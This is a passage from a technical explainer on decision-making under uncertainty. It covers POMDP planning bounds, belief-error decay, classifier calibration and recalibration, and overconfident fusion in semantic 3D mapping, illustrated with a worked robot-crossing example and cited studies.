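where the sum runs over the steps i from 1 to L. Vmax(i) is the largest total reward, positive or negative, that could still follow from step i onwards. The average E is over the states that the policy reaches according to the planner's own model, so an engineer can compute it without running the true one.

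This also limits what the agent loses by planning with q:

1. Let π* be the best policy under p, and let π′ be the policy that the planner chooses because it is best under q.
2. Under p, π* is worth at most M(π*) more than it is under q.
3. Under q, π* is worth no more than π′.
4. Under q, π′ is worth at most M(π′) more than it is under p.
5. The loss is therefore at most M(π*) + M(π′).

Suppose the crossing robot looks once and follows the label, and its planner assumes that labels are right 95% of the time when the true rate is 90%. Then Δ = 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.1 in both states. The largest remaining reward or penalty is 100, so the limit on the error in value is 10. The actual error is 1.4, because the planner expects 5.6 and the robot gets 4.2. The limit is loose because it is calculated as if every changed label could bring the worst possible penalty. For long tasks with rewards of at most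 1 per step and a constant Δ, the limit is ΔL(L + 1)/2, which grows quadratically, as in the worst case for top-label planning.

The limit is more useful for comparing actions than for predicting the loss. Lev-Yehudi and colleagues simulated an agent that had to reach a gate without hitting a wall and could measure its position accurately only in a lit area. The true observation model combined 1,126 bell curves. The planner used a single bell curve instead, which made planning much faster, but the agent still updated its real belief with the full model.

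They then compared the ordinary planner with a cautious one that subtracts the limit from each action's estimated value. The cautious planner often chose differently in the first seven steps because it tended to avoid the lit area, the only place where the two models differed. But the lit area was also where the agent could best determine its position. Caution about a model's errors can therefore lead an agent to miss its most informative observations.

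*Online POMDP Planning with Anytime Deterministic Optimality Guarantees* (Barenboim and Indelman, 2025) gives a related limit for planners that save time by leaving out some possible observations.

### When belief errors fade

Each update starts from the previous belief, so errors in one belief carry over into the next. Whether these errors build up depends on how the state changes and how informative the observations are.

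Random changes in the state reduce errors in the belief. Boyen and Koller (1998), in *Tractable Inference for Complex Stochastic Processes*, prove that, under certain assumptions, passing two beliefs through a random transition shrinks the Kullback-Leibler divergence between them by a constant factor. For example, suppose the crossing switched between clear and blocked with probability 0.1 between looks. A correct belief of 0.2 would become 0.26, and a mistaken one of 0.5 would stay at 0.5. The gap would shrink from 0.30 to 0.24, a factor of 0.8. If every step also added a new error of 0.01, the accumulated new errors could never exceed 0.01/(1 − 0.8) = 0.05, counting only these two effects. Boyen and Koller also conclude that the accumulated error stays bounded in their setting.

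The robot's crossing does not change, so only the images can correct its belief. Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2022), in *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time*, give a condition under which observations are enough to correct a belief. They call a POMDP γ-observable if any two beliefs that differ by some amount produce label frequencies that differ by at least γ times that amount. The difference between two distributions here is the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. The robot's classifier has γ = 0.8. If an agent starts from equal probabilities for all S states instead of the correct belief, the expected difference between its belief and the correct one after t steps is at most S(1 − γ⁴)ᵗ, however the state changes between steps.

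If a robot starts with a belief of 0.5 that the path is blocked instead of 0.2, the average gap between the two beliefs is 0.30 before the first look, 0.11 after one look, 0.03 after three and 0.02 after four. The theorem's limit on this gap is much looser, at 0.12 after four looks. The gap shrinks on average, but a single label can widen it. After two "clear" labels, the beliefs that started at 0.2 and 0.5 are 0.003 and 0.012, and if the next label is "blocked" they rise to 0.027 and 0.10.

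An agent can therefore ignore the distant past. *Learning in Observable POMDPs, without Computationally Intractable Oracles* (2022) gives a version of the theorem in which the agent starts from a fixed distribution L steps back and updates it using only the last L actions and observations. If L is large enough, the resulting belief is close to the true one. Golowich and colleagues use this to find nearly optimal policies in quasipolynomial time, which grows faster than any polynomial in the problem size but much more slowly than an exponential.

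These results apply when the belief contains an earlier error but all later updates are correct. A wrong observation model adds another error with each image. If the state never changes and these errors all favor the same wrong state, the belief can converge to that state, as it did for the quadrotor in dim light.

Observability is also a demanding condition. If two crossings look the same and always receive the same label, γ is 0. Dobson, Jog and Shiu (2026), in *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs*, replace it with a weaker condition that is closer to what engineers measure. A POMDP is ρ-decodable if some rule for guessing the state from the current observation is right with probability at least ρ in every state. The smallest diagonal entry of a confusion matrix gives a valid ρ, so ρ is 0.9 for the crossing robot and at least 0.516 for the taxiway heading estimator. Guessing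 at random between the two identical crossings gives a ρ of 0.5.

Their planner relies on at least one recent guess having been right. The chance that ten guesses in a row are all wrong is about one in a thousand with ρ = 0.5, and the same is true of three guesses with ρ = 0.9. The agent could ignore everything before the last correct guess, but it doesn't know when that occurred. It therefore keeps a probability for each of the last few steps that the last correct guess occurred there, together with the actions and observations since.

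Dobson and colleagues prove that this also gives nearly optimal policies in quasipolynomial time for any fixed ρ, even where belief errors fade slowly. In one of their examples, the number of steps an error takes to fade grows in proportion to the number of states. A linear program can quickly find the best ρ for a given observation model, while finding the best γ is NP-hard.

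## What overconfidence and underconfidence do to a policy

A belief update multiplies the odds of a state by a factor that depends on how often the classifier's labels are right. The crossing robot uses the classifier's confidence as its estimate of that accuracy, and the confidence can be wrong even when the labels are unchanged. A classifier is overconfident if it is right less often than its confidence implies, and underconfident if it is right more often. Either error can move the agent across a threshold where the best action changes, and can also change how much information it gathers before acting.

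### Stopping too early and never starting

In this example, the classifier's true accuracy stays at 90%, and only its reported accuracy changes. A robot that knows the true accuracy keeps looking until one label leads by two, which gives a value of 5.22.

Suppose the classifier reports 99%. After one "clear" label, the robot calculates the probability of a blockage as 0.2 × 0.01 / (0.2 × 0.01 + 0.8 × 0.99), or 0.25%. Going then seems to be worth 10 − 110 × 0.0025 = 9.72. Another look could not be worth more than 10 − 1 = 9, so the robot goes. After one "blocked" label, it calculates a 96.1% probability of a blockage and only a 4.8% chance that the next label will be "clear". Another look seems to be worth −1 + 0.048 × 6.72 = −0.68, so the robot detours. It therefore always follows the first label:

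- Expected value: −1 + 0.8 × 0.99 × 10 − 0.2 × 0.01 × 100 = 6.72
- Actual value: −1 + 0.8 × 0.90 × 10 − 0.2 × 0.10 × 100 = 4.20

Collisions rise from 0.24% of crossings to 2%. Compared with the best policy, the robot saves 1.44 by looking less but loses 1.76 through extra collisions and 0.70 through needless detours, a net loss of 1.02.

Now suppose the classifier reports 60%. Each "clear" label then divides the odds of a blockage by only 1.5. The calculated probability falls from 20% to 14.3% after one such label, 10% after two and 6.9% after three. Going beats the detour only below 9.1%, so the robot needs three "clear" labels in a row, and going would then be worth 2.41. Working backwards from that point gives the value of each look:

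- Third look, after two "clear" labels: −1 + 0.58 × 2.41 = 0.40
- Second look, after one "clear" label: −1 + 0.571 × 0.40 = −0.77
- First look: −1 + 0.56 × 0 = −1

The third look would be worth taking, but the second would not, so the robot never takes the first. It detours at every crossing and gets 0.

| Reported accuracy | Policy | Value the planner expects | Actual value | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
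| 60% | Detour without looking | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 75% | Look until one label leads by two | 2.00 | 5.22 | 0.24% |
| 90% | Look until one label leads by two | 5.22 | 5.22 | 0.24% |
| 95% | Look until one label leads by two | 5.71 | 5.22 | 0.24% |
| 99% | Follow the first label | 6.72 | 4.20 | 2% |

The planner chooses the best policy for any reported accuracy from 75% to 95%. Reporting 75%, an error of 15 percentage points, therefore doesn't lower the policy's value, but reporting 99%, an error of nine points, lowers it by 1.02. Above about 95.5%, the policy changes and the robot goes after a single "clear" label. The policy also changes at several points below 75%, and below about 67% the robot never looks.

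Underconfidence lowers this robot's performance five times as much as overconfidence does, but it causes no collisions, so a company that counted only accidents would not notice the problem.

### The loss from crossing a threshold

Suppose the robot has no time for another look and should go only if the probability of a blockage is below 9.1%. If the classifier gives a probability of 5% but the true frequency of blockages among similar images is 12%, the robot goes and loses 3.2 on average, when a detour would have lost nothing. If the classifier gives 12% and the true frequency is 5%, the robot detours and forgoes an average gain of 4.5.

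In general, the loss is 110 × |f − 0.091| if the forecast and the true frequency f are on opposite sides of the threshold, and zero if they are on the same side. A forecast of 12% for images that show a blockage 60% of the time is very poor, but it causes no loss because the robot should detour at either probability.

### Why a planner can act on a calibrated forecast

If a forecast is calibrated for every state, an agent that makes a single decision can treat it as the truth. Simeone gives a short proof, which goes as follows:

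1. Group together all images that receive the same list of probabilities q.
2. Calibration means that state s occurs in a fraction q(s) of the group.
3. The average reward of action a over the group is therefore Σ q(s) R(s, a), which is exactly what the planner calculates from the forecast.
4. The action with the highest calculated reward is thus also the best single action for the group. The same holds for every other group, so no rule that uses only the forecast can do better.

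*Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2025) calls the two resulting guarantees "no surprises" (the agent gets the average reward it expects) and "no regrets" (it could not have gained by responding to the forecasts differently). For a robot whose classifier reports 75% accuracy, only the first guarantee fails. Both fail if the classifier reports 99%.

Conversely, only a calibrated forecast satisfies "no regrets" for every possible decision. Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, consider an agent that names a probability a and receives 1 − (a − y)², where y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. An agent that trusts the forecast does best to name it. If the true frequency differs from the forecast, naming the true frequency instead would raise the agent's average payoff by the square of the difference.

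Calibration makes a forecast trustworthy but not necessarily useful, as with the classifier that ignores the image and always gives a blockage 20%. The Brier score, the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, measures both properties at once, and lower is better. It is the sum of a penalty for miscalibration and a penalty for leaving outcomes uncertain:

| Forecast | Miscalibration | Remaining uncertainty | Brier score | Value after one look |
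|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 20% | 0 | 0.160 | 0.160 | −1 |
| Calibrated: 2.7% or 69.2% | 0 | 0.075 | 0.075 | 4.20 |
| Overconfident: 0.25% or 96.1% | 0.019 | 0.075 | 0.094 | 4.20 |

The last column assumes that the robot must decide after one look. In that case, the overconfident forecast is as valuable as the calibrated one and much more valuable than the calibrated forecast that ignores the image. Overconfidence reduces the value the robot achieves only when the robot can choose to look again.

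### Small calibration errors near a threshold

A low expected calibration error (ECE) does not guarantee a low loss. Suppose half of the robot's images have a forecast blockage probability of 8% and the other half 28%, while blockages actually occur in 12% of the first group and 28% of the second. The ECE is 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.02. The robot goes in the first group, losing 3.2 per crossing there and 0.5 × 3.2 = 1.6 per crossing overall. If the forecasts were 12% and 24% instead, the ECE would still be 0.02, but the loss would be zero.

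The ECE does set an upper limit on the loss. When a forecast falls on the wrong side of the threshold, the true frequency is no farther from the threshold than it is from the forecast, so the robot loses at most 110 × 0.02 = 2.2 per crossing. The factor of 110 comes from the payoffs, so the same calibration error can cause a larger loss when the stakes are higher.

Calibration decision loss (CDL), which Hu and Wu introduced in 2024, measures the harm directly. For a given decision, it compares the reward of an agent that takes the forecasts at face value with the reward of one that knows the true frequency behind each forecast. The CDL is the largest such gap over all decisions with payoffs between 0 and 1. Gopalan and Hu prove that

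ECE² ≤ CDL ≤ 2 × ECE.

Two classifiers with an ECE of 0.05 can lie near opposite ends of this range. The first always forecasts 50% for an event that happens 55% of the time. An agent that must guess the outcome, and guesses "no" at 50%, is right 45% of the time instead of 55%, a loss of 0.10. The second classifier's forecasts are spread evenly from 5% to 100%, and each is five points too high. For any threshold, the forecast and the true probability fall on opposite sides in only about 5% of cases, and in those cases the true probability is close to the threshold. The loss is therefore at most 0.0026, about a fortieth of the first. To find the worst-case loss, it is enough to check decisions with two actions and one threshold, like the robot's choice between going and detouring, because some decision of this kind always comes arbitrarily close to the worst case.

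Gopalan and colleagues show that, in general, no finite number of test images is enough to estimate the CDL, because the agent in the comparison can respond differently to every distinct forecast. The estimate becomes feasible if this agent may only correct the forecasts in ways that never reverse the order of two forecasts.

Another weakness of the ECE is that it can jump when forecasts barely change. Hartline, Wu and Yang (2025), in *Smooth Calibration and Decision Making*, describe a weather forecaster who announces a 50.01% chance of rain on the half of days when it stays dry and a 49.99% chance on the half when it rains. The ECE is 50.01%, but it would be zero if the forecaster rounded both numbers to 50%.

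Smooth calibration error avoids the jump. It is the largest average you can get by multiplying each forecast's error by a weight between −1 and 1, where the weights may change only gradually with the forecast. Forecasts of 49.99% and 50.01% must therefore receive almost the same weight, so their opposite errors nearly cancel. The weather forecaster's smooth calibration error is about 0.0001. But a person who takes an umbrella whenever the forecast chance of rain exceeds 50% makes the wrong choice every day, so forecasts can lead to the worst possible decisions even when their smooth calibration error is tiny.

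Hartline and colleagues repair such forecasts by adding random noise, which mixes the two kinds of day so that the umbrella decision is right about half the time instead of never. With too little noise, the agent can still tell the two kinds of day apart, and with too much, the forecasts move far from the truth. If the original forecasts are an average distance ε from calibrated ones, the best amount of noise reduces both the ECE and the CDL to the order of √ε. For example, if ε is 0.0001, √ε is 0.01. Hartline and colleagues prove that no method that only adjusts individual forecasts can guarantee an error of a smaller order.

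### Calibrating for the available actions

Calibrating the whole list of probabilities becomes impractical with many classes because the number of possible lists grows exponentially with the number of classes. *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* (Zhao, Kim and colleagues, 2021) proposes a weaker requirement called decision calibration. A forecast is decision calibrated for a set of decisions if the average loss it predicts equals the average loss that occurs, for every decision in the set and every rule that would be optimal for one of them.

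Older definitions of calibration are special cases of decision calibration. Calibration of the top label, which ECE usually measures, is equivalent to decision calibration for agents that either name a class or say "I don't know". It therefore offers no guarantee to a planner whose actions have other payoffs. Calibration of the full list of probabilities is equivalent to decision calibration for all possible decisions.

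Most agents choose among a small number K of actions. Zhao and colleagues prove that, in this case, the number of labelled examples needed grows only polynomially with K and the number of classes. Their method has four steps:

1. Divide the possible forecasts into K regions, one for each action that some payoff table would recommend.
2. Search for the division in which the average forecast and the average outcome differ most within the regions.
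3. Shift all forecasts in each region by that region's average error.
4. Repeat until no division shows a large difference.

With its known payoffs, the crossing robot has only two forecast regions, below 9.1% and above it. In the example with the 8% and 28% forecasts, the lower region has an average forecast of 8% and a blockage frequency of 12%. The method raises the forecast to 12%, so the robot no longer goes at those crossings.

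Zhao and colleagues tested the method on a network that sorts photographs of skin lesions into seven categories with about 90% accuracy. A hypothetical hospital used the network's forecasts to decide whether to treat each patient. Before recalibration, the hospital's actual loss was generally much greater than the forecasts had predicted. Afterwards, the two almost matched. Zhao and colleagues also generated 500 random payoff tables with three actions each. About five rounds of adjustment reduced the gap between predicted and actual loss, but actual loss fell only slightly, so the decisions were not much better. The benefit was smaller on ImageNet, a photograph collection with 1,000 classes.

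The search in step 2 is the difficult part. *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (2024) shows that decision calibration needs few examples but is computationally inefficient even with two actions. Zhao and colleagues approximate the search with gradient descent. The 2024 paper instead extends smooth calibration to many classes by requiring it for every yes-or-no question about whether the true class belongs to a given subset.

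A designer who expects some miscalibration to remain can also move the threshold. Rothblum and Yona (2022), in *Decision-Making under Miscalibration*, choose the threshold that minimises the worst regret over all forecasts with a given calibration error. Their main example is a treatment worth giving if the risk of disease is above 5%. Treating a patient with a forecast risk of 4% can still be sensible, because the true risk may be higher and missing a sick patient does 19 times as much harm as treating a healthy one.

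A simplified version for the crossing robot shows when such a change makes sense. Suppose the forecast is 5% but could be off by up to 15 percentage points, so the true frequency is between 0% and 20%. If the robot goes, the worst case is 20%, and it loses 12 compared with the detour. If it detours, the worst case is 0%, and it forgoes 10. The robot should therefore detour, although 5% is below the usual threshold of 9.1%. If the forecast could be off by only four points, the usual threshold would be best, because the largest possible regret there would be the same for going and detouring. Rothblum and Yona likewise find that the threshold moves only if the costs are sufficiently unequal. In tests on data about patients with brain injuries, the more cautious threshold led to better decisions in some natural cases.

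### When one decision leads to another

Calibration guarantees hold on average over a fixed population of images, but an agent that acts repeatedly changes the population. Suppose the robot's classifier is calibrated on first looks, so it gives "blocked" a probability of 69.2% whenever the image looks blocked. If the robot takes a second look only after a "clear" label, only 2.7% of its second images show blocked crossings, compared with 20% of its first images. When one of these second images looks blocked, the crossing is blocked only 20% of the time, but the network still forecasts 69.2%. A correct belief update fixes this by replacing the old base rate, provided the errors in the two images are independent.

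A calibrated belief is also not enough for the agent to decide whether to gather more information, because the best action depends on how informative the next image will be. After one "clear" label, the robot's calibrated belief in a blockage is 2.7%. If the next label is a fresh one with 90% accuracy, looking is worth 8.12 and going is worth 7.03, so the robot should look. If the next image would only repeat the first, looking is worth 6.03, so the robot should go.

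The same limit applies to models of how actions change the state. *Calibrated Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Kuleshov and colleagues, 2019) proves that a calibrated transition model gives a policy's correct average value. This does not guarantee that a planner can use the model to find a better policy. For example, a model that ignores the action and always predicts the overall mix of next states can be calibrated on the recorded data, but it makes every action look equally good.

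### Class probabilities in a driving simulator

These limits leave open how much calibration matters for a complete system. Shah, Ivanovic and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based Motion Planning* using nuPlan, a benchmark in which a simulated car drives through recorded traffic scenes. In their tests, other road users reacted to the car, and its earlier decisions affected the situations it faced later.

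The system's predictor forecasts where each nearby road user will be over the next few seconds, as a mixture of bell curves. The planner then finds a smooth path that keeps the probability of a collision with each road user low at every step. It draws an ellipse around each predicted position, large enough to contain the road user with a chosen probability, then enlarges the ellipse by the size of the vehicles and keeps the path outside it. A less certain prediction gives a larger ellipse and leaves the car less room.

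Shah and colleagues compared two predictors with nearly identical networks. Trajectron++ receives each road user's position and motion. HAICU also receives the classifier's probabilities for each road user's class, which matter because cyclists and cars move differently. A third predictor assumes that everyone keeps moving at a constant velocity, with a fixed margin of uncertainty. The table gives nuPlan's overall driving score (higher is better) and two measures of the predictions (lower is better). The negative log-likelihood is high when a predictor gave little probability to what happened.

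| Predictor | Score, planning 3 seconds ahead | Score, 8 seconds ahead | Negative log-likelihood, 8 seconds | ECE, 3 seconds | ECE, 8 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectron++ | 0.64 | 0.55 | 3.29 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| HAICU | 0.72 | 0.79 | 1.95 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Constant velocity | 0.70 | 0.72 | 1,720 | 0.08 | 0.14 |

At 8 seconds, HAICU's lead over Trajectron++ is far larger than the standard errors of 0.04 to 0.06, but its lead over constant velocity is not. The car with HAICU also had more time to spare before a possible collision (2.52 seconds, against 1.19 with Trajectron++) and a smoother ride, even though HAICU's predictions were less accurate. Its best guesses were on average 5.70 metres from the true path, compared with 4.71 metres for Trajectron++.

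Shah and colleagues conclude that, for planners of this kind, the quality of the predicted distribution matters more than the accuracy of the best guess. The evidence for this is mixed. They rely on likelihood and entropy, since HAICU's predictions were both more concentrated and more likely to cover what happened. The ECE does not support their conclusion, because it was the same for both networks at 8 seconds and highest for HAICU at 3 seconds. Likelihood does not explain all the results either. The constant-velocity predictor had by far the worst likelihood but led to much better driving than Trajectron++.

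The link to class uncertainty is also indirect. nuPlan has no class probabilities, so Shah and colleagues trained both networks on another dataset that does. HAICU therefore had no class probabilities to use while driving in the simulator, and its advantage there must come from what it learned in training. Shah and colleagues propose adding a perception system that would supply class probabilities and training the predictors on nuPlan itself.

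They also made the predictions more or less certain by multiplying the covariance (the spread of each bell curve) by a constant before passing it to the planner.

| Covariance multiplied by | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score with HAICU | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Score with Trajectron++ | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.47 |

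Inflating the uncertainty made the driving worse with both predictors. Shrinking it to a third raised HAICU's score from 0.73 to 0.77, which Shah and colleagues take as a sign that its predictions were too cautious. But the gain could be noise, because the standard errors are 0.03 and 0.04 and the unscaled score of 0.73 is lower than the 0.79 in the main comparison. With the covariance cut to a quarter, the car covered 70% of the distance a human expert covered, up from 60%, but its average time to a possible collision fell from 3.19 to 2.27 seconds. Doubling the covariance also reduced this time, so larger ellipses did not make the car safer by that measure.

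### Repairing the confidence

The simplest repair is temperature scaling, which divides the classifier's raw scores by one number T before applying softmax. An engineer chooses T so that the probabilities fit labelled images that the network did not train on. The overconfident robot's scores might be 4.6 for the chosen label and 0 for the other, which gives 99%. With T = 2.09, the scores become 2.2 and 0, which gives the correct 90%, and the robot's value rises from 4.20 to 5.22. The underconfident classifier needs a T of about 0.18. Temperature scaling never changes which label has the highest probability, so it does not help a top-label planner.

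Platt scaling multiplies the score by one number and adds another, so it can correct a wrong base rate, which multiplication alone cannot. For the classifier trained on equal numbers of clear and blocked crossings, adding ln(0.2/0.8) = −1.39 to the score for "blocked" lowers its predicted probability from 90% to the correct 69.2%.

Isotonic regression is more flexible and allows any correction that never reverses the order of two forecasts. The usual algorithm sorts the forecasts and averages neighbouring outcomes wherever they are out of order. Suppose the forecasts of a blockage are 2%, 5%, 10%, 30% and 60%, and only the second and fifth crossings were blocked, so the outcomes are 0, 1, 0, 0 and 1. The algorithm averages the middle three, which are out of order, and the corrected forecasts are 0, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 and 1. Five images are too few, since the first crossing would now count as certainly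 clear. Gopalan and colleagues prove that, with enough data, one such correction is nearly as good for every decision at once as the best order-preserving correction. They give a similar guarantee for a method that sorts forecasts into bins of equal size and replaces each with the frequency in its bin.

Other methods change how the network produces its probabilities. An ensemble averages the outputs of several networks trained separately on the same task. If five networks give the label "clear" probabilities of 0.99, 0.95, 0.85, 0.60 and 0.30, the average is 0.74, lower than the confidence of the three most certain networks. Monte Carlo dropout gets similarly varied predictions from a single network. Both methods lower confidence where the predictions differ, but neither helps if all the predictions are wrong in the same way.

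Malik and colleagues found that such models still benefited from recalibration. In their method, an agent alternates between acting and learning a model of how its actions change the state, and each time recalibrates the model on a part of its experience that it has set aside. In one test, an agent ordered perishable goods for a supermarket chain, using a dropout network to forecast demand for the 100 best-selling items. Its goal was to minimise the sum of wasted and missing items.

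| | Recalibrated | Not recalibrated | Fixed rule (1.5 times expected demand) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waste, as a share of items shipped | 2.2% | 1.0% | 4.1% |
| Unmet demand, as a share of items shipped | 2.8% | 5.4% | 3.5% |
| Total reward | −16,793 | −20,506 | −25,516 |

The agent without recalibration ordered too little. In another test, a recalibrated ensemble model for controlling a simulated running robot reached nearly optimal performance with half as much experience. Malik and colleagues point out that a badly calibrated model can still work well if it ranks the actions correctly. The crossing robot's planner ranks them correctly for any reported accuracy between 75% and 95%.

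Recalibration holds only for images like those used to fit it. Suppose engineers fitted T = 2.09 in summer, and in snow the labels are right only 70% of the time although the raw scores are as high as before. The classifier still outputs 90%, and the robot looks until one label leads by two. It now collides in 3.1% of crossings, and its value is 0.21 instead of the 5.22 it computes when planning. The summer temperature is still better than none, because without it the robot would follow the first label and get −1.4. A robot that planned with the true accuracy in snow could get 0.66. The traffic light classifier of Schäfers and colleagues failed in the same way on noisy images.

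An agent's own behaviour can also keep it from discovering the error. Malik and colleagues give the example of a model that wrongly predicts that an action always leads to a bad state. The agent never tries the action, so it never gets the data that would correct the model. Their tests on a simpler problem, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options with unknown rewards, suggest that the effect can be large. On census data, recalibration raised the total reward from 208 to 604, out of a possible 1,200.

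The underconfident crossing robot is in the same position, because it always detours and never looks. It could test its classifier by looking twice at each of 20 crossings, even without learning which ones were blocked. If errors are independent, the two labels agree 82% of the time when accuracy is 90%, and 52% of the time when it is 60%. The 40 looks would have a total cost of 40, which the better policy would make up in eight crossings.

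## When the same mistake repeats from one image to the next

Looking twice at each of 20 crossings tests the robot's classifier only if the two labels do not share the same fault. Suppose the labels agree at 91% of crossings. That rate fits a classifier that is right 95% of the time and makes independent errors, but it fits equally well one that is right 90% of the time and whose second label copies the first at half of the crossings. The robot should act differently in the two cases because a copied label adds no new information.

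The standard belief update treats all labels as fresh. It assumes that errors are independent given the state:

P(o₁, o₂ | s) = P(o₁ | s) × P(o₂ | s).

Two labels of the same crossing will usually agree even if the classifier's mistakes are independent, because both labels depend on whether the crossing is blocked. The assumption is that, once the state s is known, a mistake in one image does not make a mistake in the next more likely. Without this assumption, the formula needs P(o₂ | o₁, s) in place of P(o₂ | s).

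The assumption that errors are independent from one image to the next fails when the camera stays in one place. Shadows, fog, a dirty lens or an oddly painted trailer persist between images but are not part of the state, and two nearly identical images usually get the same label. Suppose a shadow makes the classifier mislabel every image at 10% of clear crossings and 10% of blocked ones, and the classifier is always right at the others. This classifier has the same confusion matrix the robot has used so far. A test set with one image of each crossing cannot distinguish it from a classifier whose errors are independent between images.

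### A second look that adds nothing

At crossings where every label repeats the first, the policy of looking until one label leads by two always takes two looks, and its value is

−2 + 0.8 × 0.9 × 10 − 0.2 × 0.1 × 100 = 3.2.

The planner expects a value of 5.22 with a second look, compared with 4.20 for going or detouring on the first label. But when the second image repeats the first one's mistake, the second look gives no new information and only adds a penalty of 1. Collisions stay at 2% of crossings instead of falling to the 0.24% the planner expects, so the chance of at least one collision in 50 crossings is 64% instead of 11%.

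In this example, the robot's probabilities are calibrated after a single image. After one "clear" label, the crossing is blocked 2.7% of the time, as the robot calculates. After two "clear" labels, the robot calculates 0.3%, but the true figure is still 2.7%. After two "blocked" labels, it calculates 95.3%, but the true figure is 69.2%. Recalibrating the classifier on single images would change nothing, because the error arises only when the robot combines labels from more than one image.

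Most real cases lie between fresh labels and perfect copies. In the table, each label after the first copies the previous one with a fixed probability and is otherwise a fresh draw. The planner computes an expected value of 5.22 in every row.

| Chance of a copy | Average looks | Collisions per crossing | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.44 | 0.24% | 5.22 |
| 25% | 2.33 | 0.86% | 4.47 |
| 50% | 2.21 | 1.43% | 3.79 |
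| 75% | 2.10 | 1.84% | 3.32 |
| 100% | 2.00 | 2.00% | 3.20 |

Once roughly a third of the labels are copies, the robot would do better to act on the first one.

A robot that knew the chance of a copy could update correctly. If that chance is 50%, a second "clear" label follows a first with probability 0.95 when the crossing is clear and 0.55 when it is blocked. The robot would then divide the odds of a blockage by 0.95/0.55, or about 1.7, instead of 9. A second label that contradicts the first still changes the odds by a factor of 9, because it cannot be a copy.

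### Overconfident 3D maps

The best evidence that this happens with real images comes from semantic 3D mapping. A robot moves a camera through a room, builds a 3D model from small cubes called voxels, and gives each voxel a probability for every class, such as "chair" or "floor". A neural network labels the pixels of each image, and a fusion rule combines its predictions for each voxel across all the images that show it. The most common rule multiplies the probabilities and rescales them, which is the belief update for a state that never changes and has a uniform prior.

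The same sofa may appear in dozens of nearly identical images. *On the Overconfidence Problem in Semantic 3D Mapping* (Correia Marques, Zhai and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a network that assigns probabilities of 0.49 and 0.51 to two classes from each of 50 neighbouring viewpoints. Multiplying the 50 predictions turns this near-tie into 88% confidence in the second class.

They tested the effect on ScanNet, a collection of real indoor scans with 20 classes, using Segformer, which takes colour images, and ESANet, which takes colour and depth. They fitted a temperature for each network on 21 scans, then built maps of 100 others by multiplication. Their main score, mean expected calibration error (mECE), is the average of the usual calibration errors calculated separately for the voxels of each true class, so rare classes count as much as common ones.

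| Network | Temperature fitted to | mECE of pixels | mECE of voxels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Segformer | Nothing | 0.124 | 0.451 |
| Segformer | Single images | 0.114 | 0.450 |
| Segformer | Finished maps | 0.546 | 0.176 |
| ESANet | Nothing | 0.187 | 0.292 |
| ESANet | Single images | 0.159 | 0.294 |
| ESANet | Finished maps | 0.656 | 0.177 |

Calibrating the images improved the pixel scores slightly and left the map scores unchanged. Comparisons between rows are more informative than the absolute scores, which are hard to interpret because grouping by true class gives even a perfectly calibrated classifier a score above zero. For example, the crossing robot's classifier would score 0.23 with calibrated probabilities, since every "blocked" label on a truly blocked crossing is right although its confidence is only 69%.

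The third and sixth rows show why one temperature cannot suit both images and maps. If every label comes with exactly one copy, a temperature of 2 lowers the confidence of each from 90% to 75%. Each then multiplies the odds by 3, and the pair multiplies them by the correct factor of 9, but the confidence for each image by itself is much too low. The right temperature depends on the number of copies, so a value fitted to slow camera movements would be too high for fast ones. Adjusting the temperature also corrects only the belief. The crossing robot would still take its useless second look, because its planner would still treat the next label as new evidence.

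Other fusion rules avoid the multiplication. The table compares them for a voxel with two possible classes. In one case, ten images give "chair" a probability of 0.9. In the other, three images give it 0.6 and a fourth gives it 0.01.

| Fusion rule | Ten images at 0.9 | Three at 0.6, one at 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply and rescale | Above 0.999999 | 0.03 |
| Geometric mean | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| Average | 0.90 | 0.45 |
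| Share of images with "chair" as top label | 1.00 | 0.75 |

Averaging is correct if the images are copies, and it limits the influence of any one extreme image. But if the ten images were independent, near-certainty would be justified, and averaging would never produce it.

On the 100 test scans, Correia Marques and colleagues found that averaging rules generally did well and that multiplication was among the worst calibrated. They judged the maps by mECE, the Brier score and a calibration error computed for each predicted class. Fitting a separate temperature for each class often made the maps much less accurate. They also trained their own rule, GLFS, which learns how far to multiply or average, which temperature to use and how much weight to give each pixel. It usually beat the other rules on either accuracy or calibration.

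The evidence that better maps lead to better decisions is less clear. The same researchers gave the maps to an agent that searches simulated homes for an object such as a chair. Over 500 episodes, it succeeded 60.4% of the time with averaged maps and 59.6% of the time when it relied on single images. The standard error is about 2.2 percentage points, so the difference could easily be due to chance. With perfect labels, the agent succeeded 72.4% of the time.

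### Giving doubtful images less weight

Morilla-Cabello, Mur-Labadia and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Fusion for Bayesian Semantic Mapping*, kept the multiplication but weakened the images that go into it. They changed the rule in two ways:

- **Regularisation** mixes each prediction with equal probabilities for all classes, using 70% of the prediction and 30% of the even split. With two classes, a prediction of 0.99 becomes 0.84, and its effect on the odds drops from a factor of 99 to about 5.
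- **Confidence weighting** measures how much the predictions vary over 32 runs of Monte Carlo dropout. It then raises each prediction to a power that is smaller when the variation is larger. If the weight relative to the steadiest prediction so far is one half, a factor of 9 in the odds counts as 3.

The network trained on photographs from different places than the test scenes, so that it would be tested on unfamiliar images. The tests covered two simulated buildings and three ScanNet scenes. Mean IoU is the overlap between the predicted and true regions for each class, divided by the total area they cover and averaged over the classes. All figures are percentages.

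| Fusion rule | Simulated, mean IoU | Simulated, accuracy | ScanNet, mean IoU | ScanNet, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 32.3 | 89.1 | 20.8 | 53.1 |
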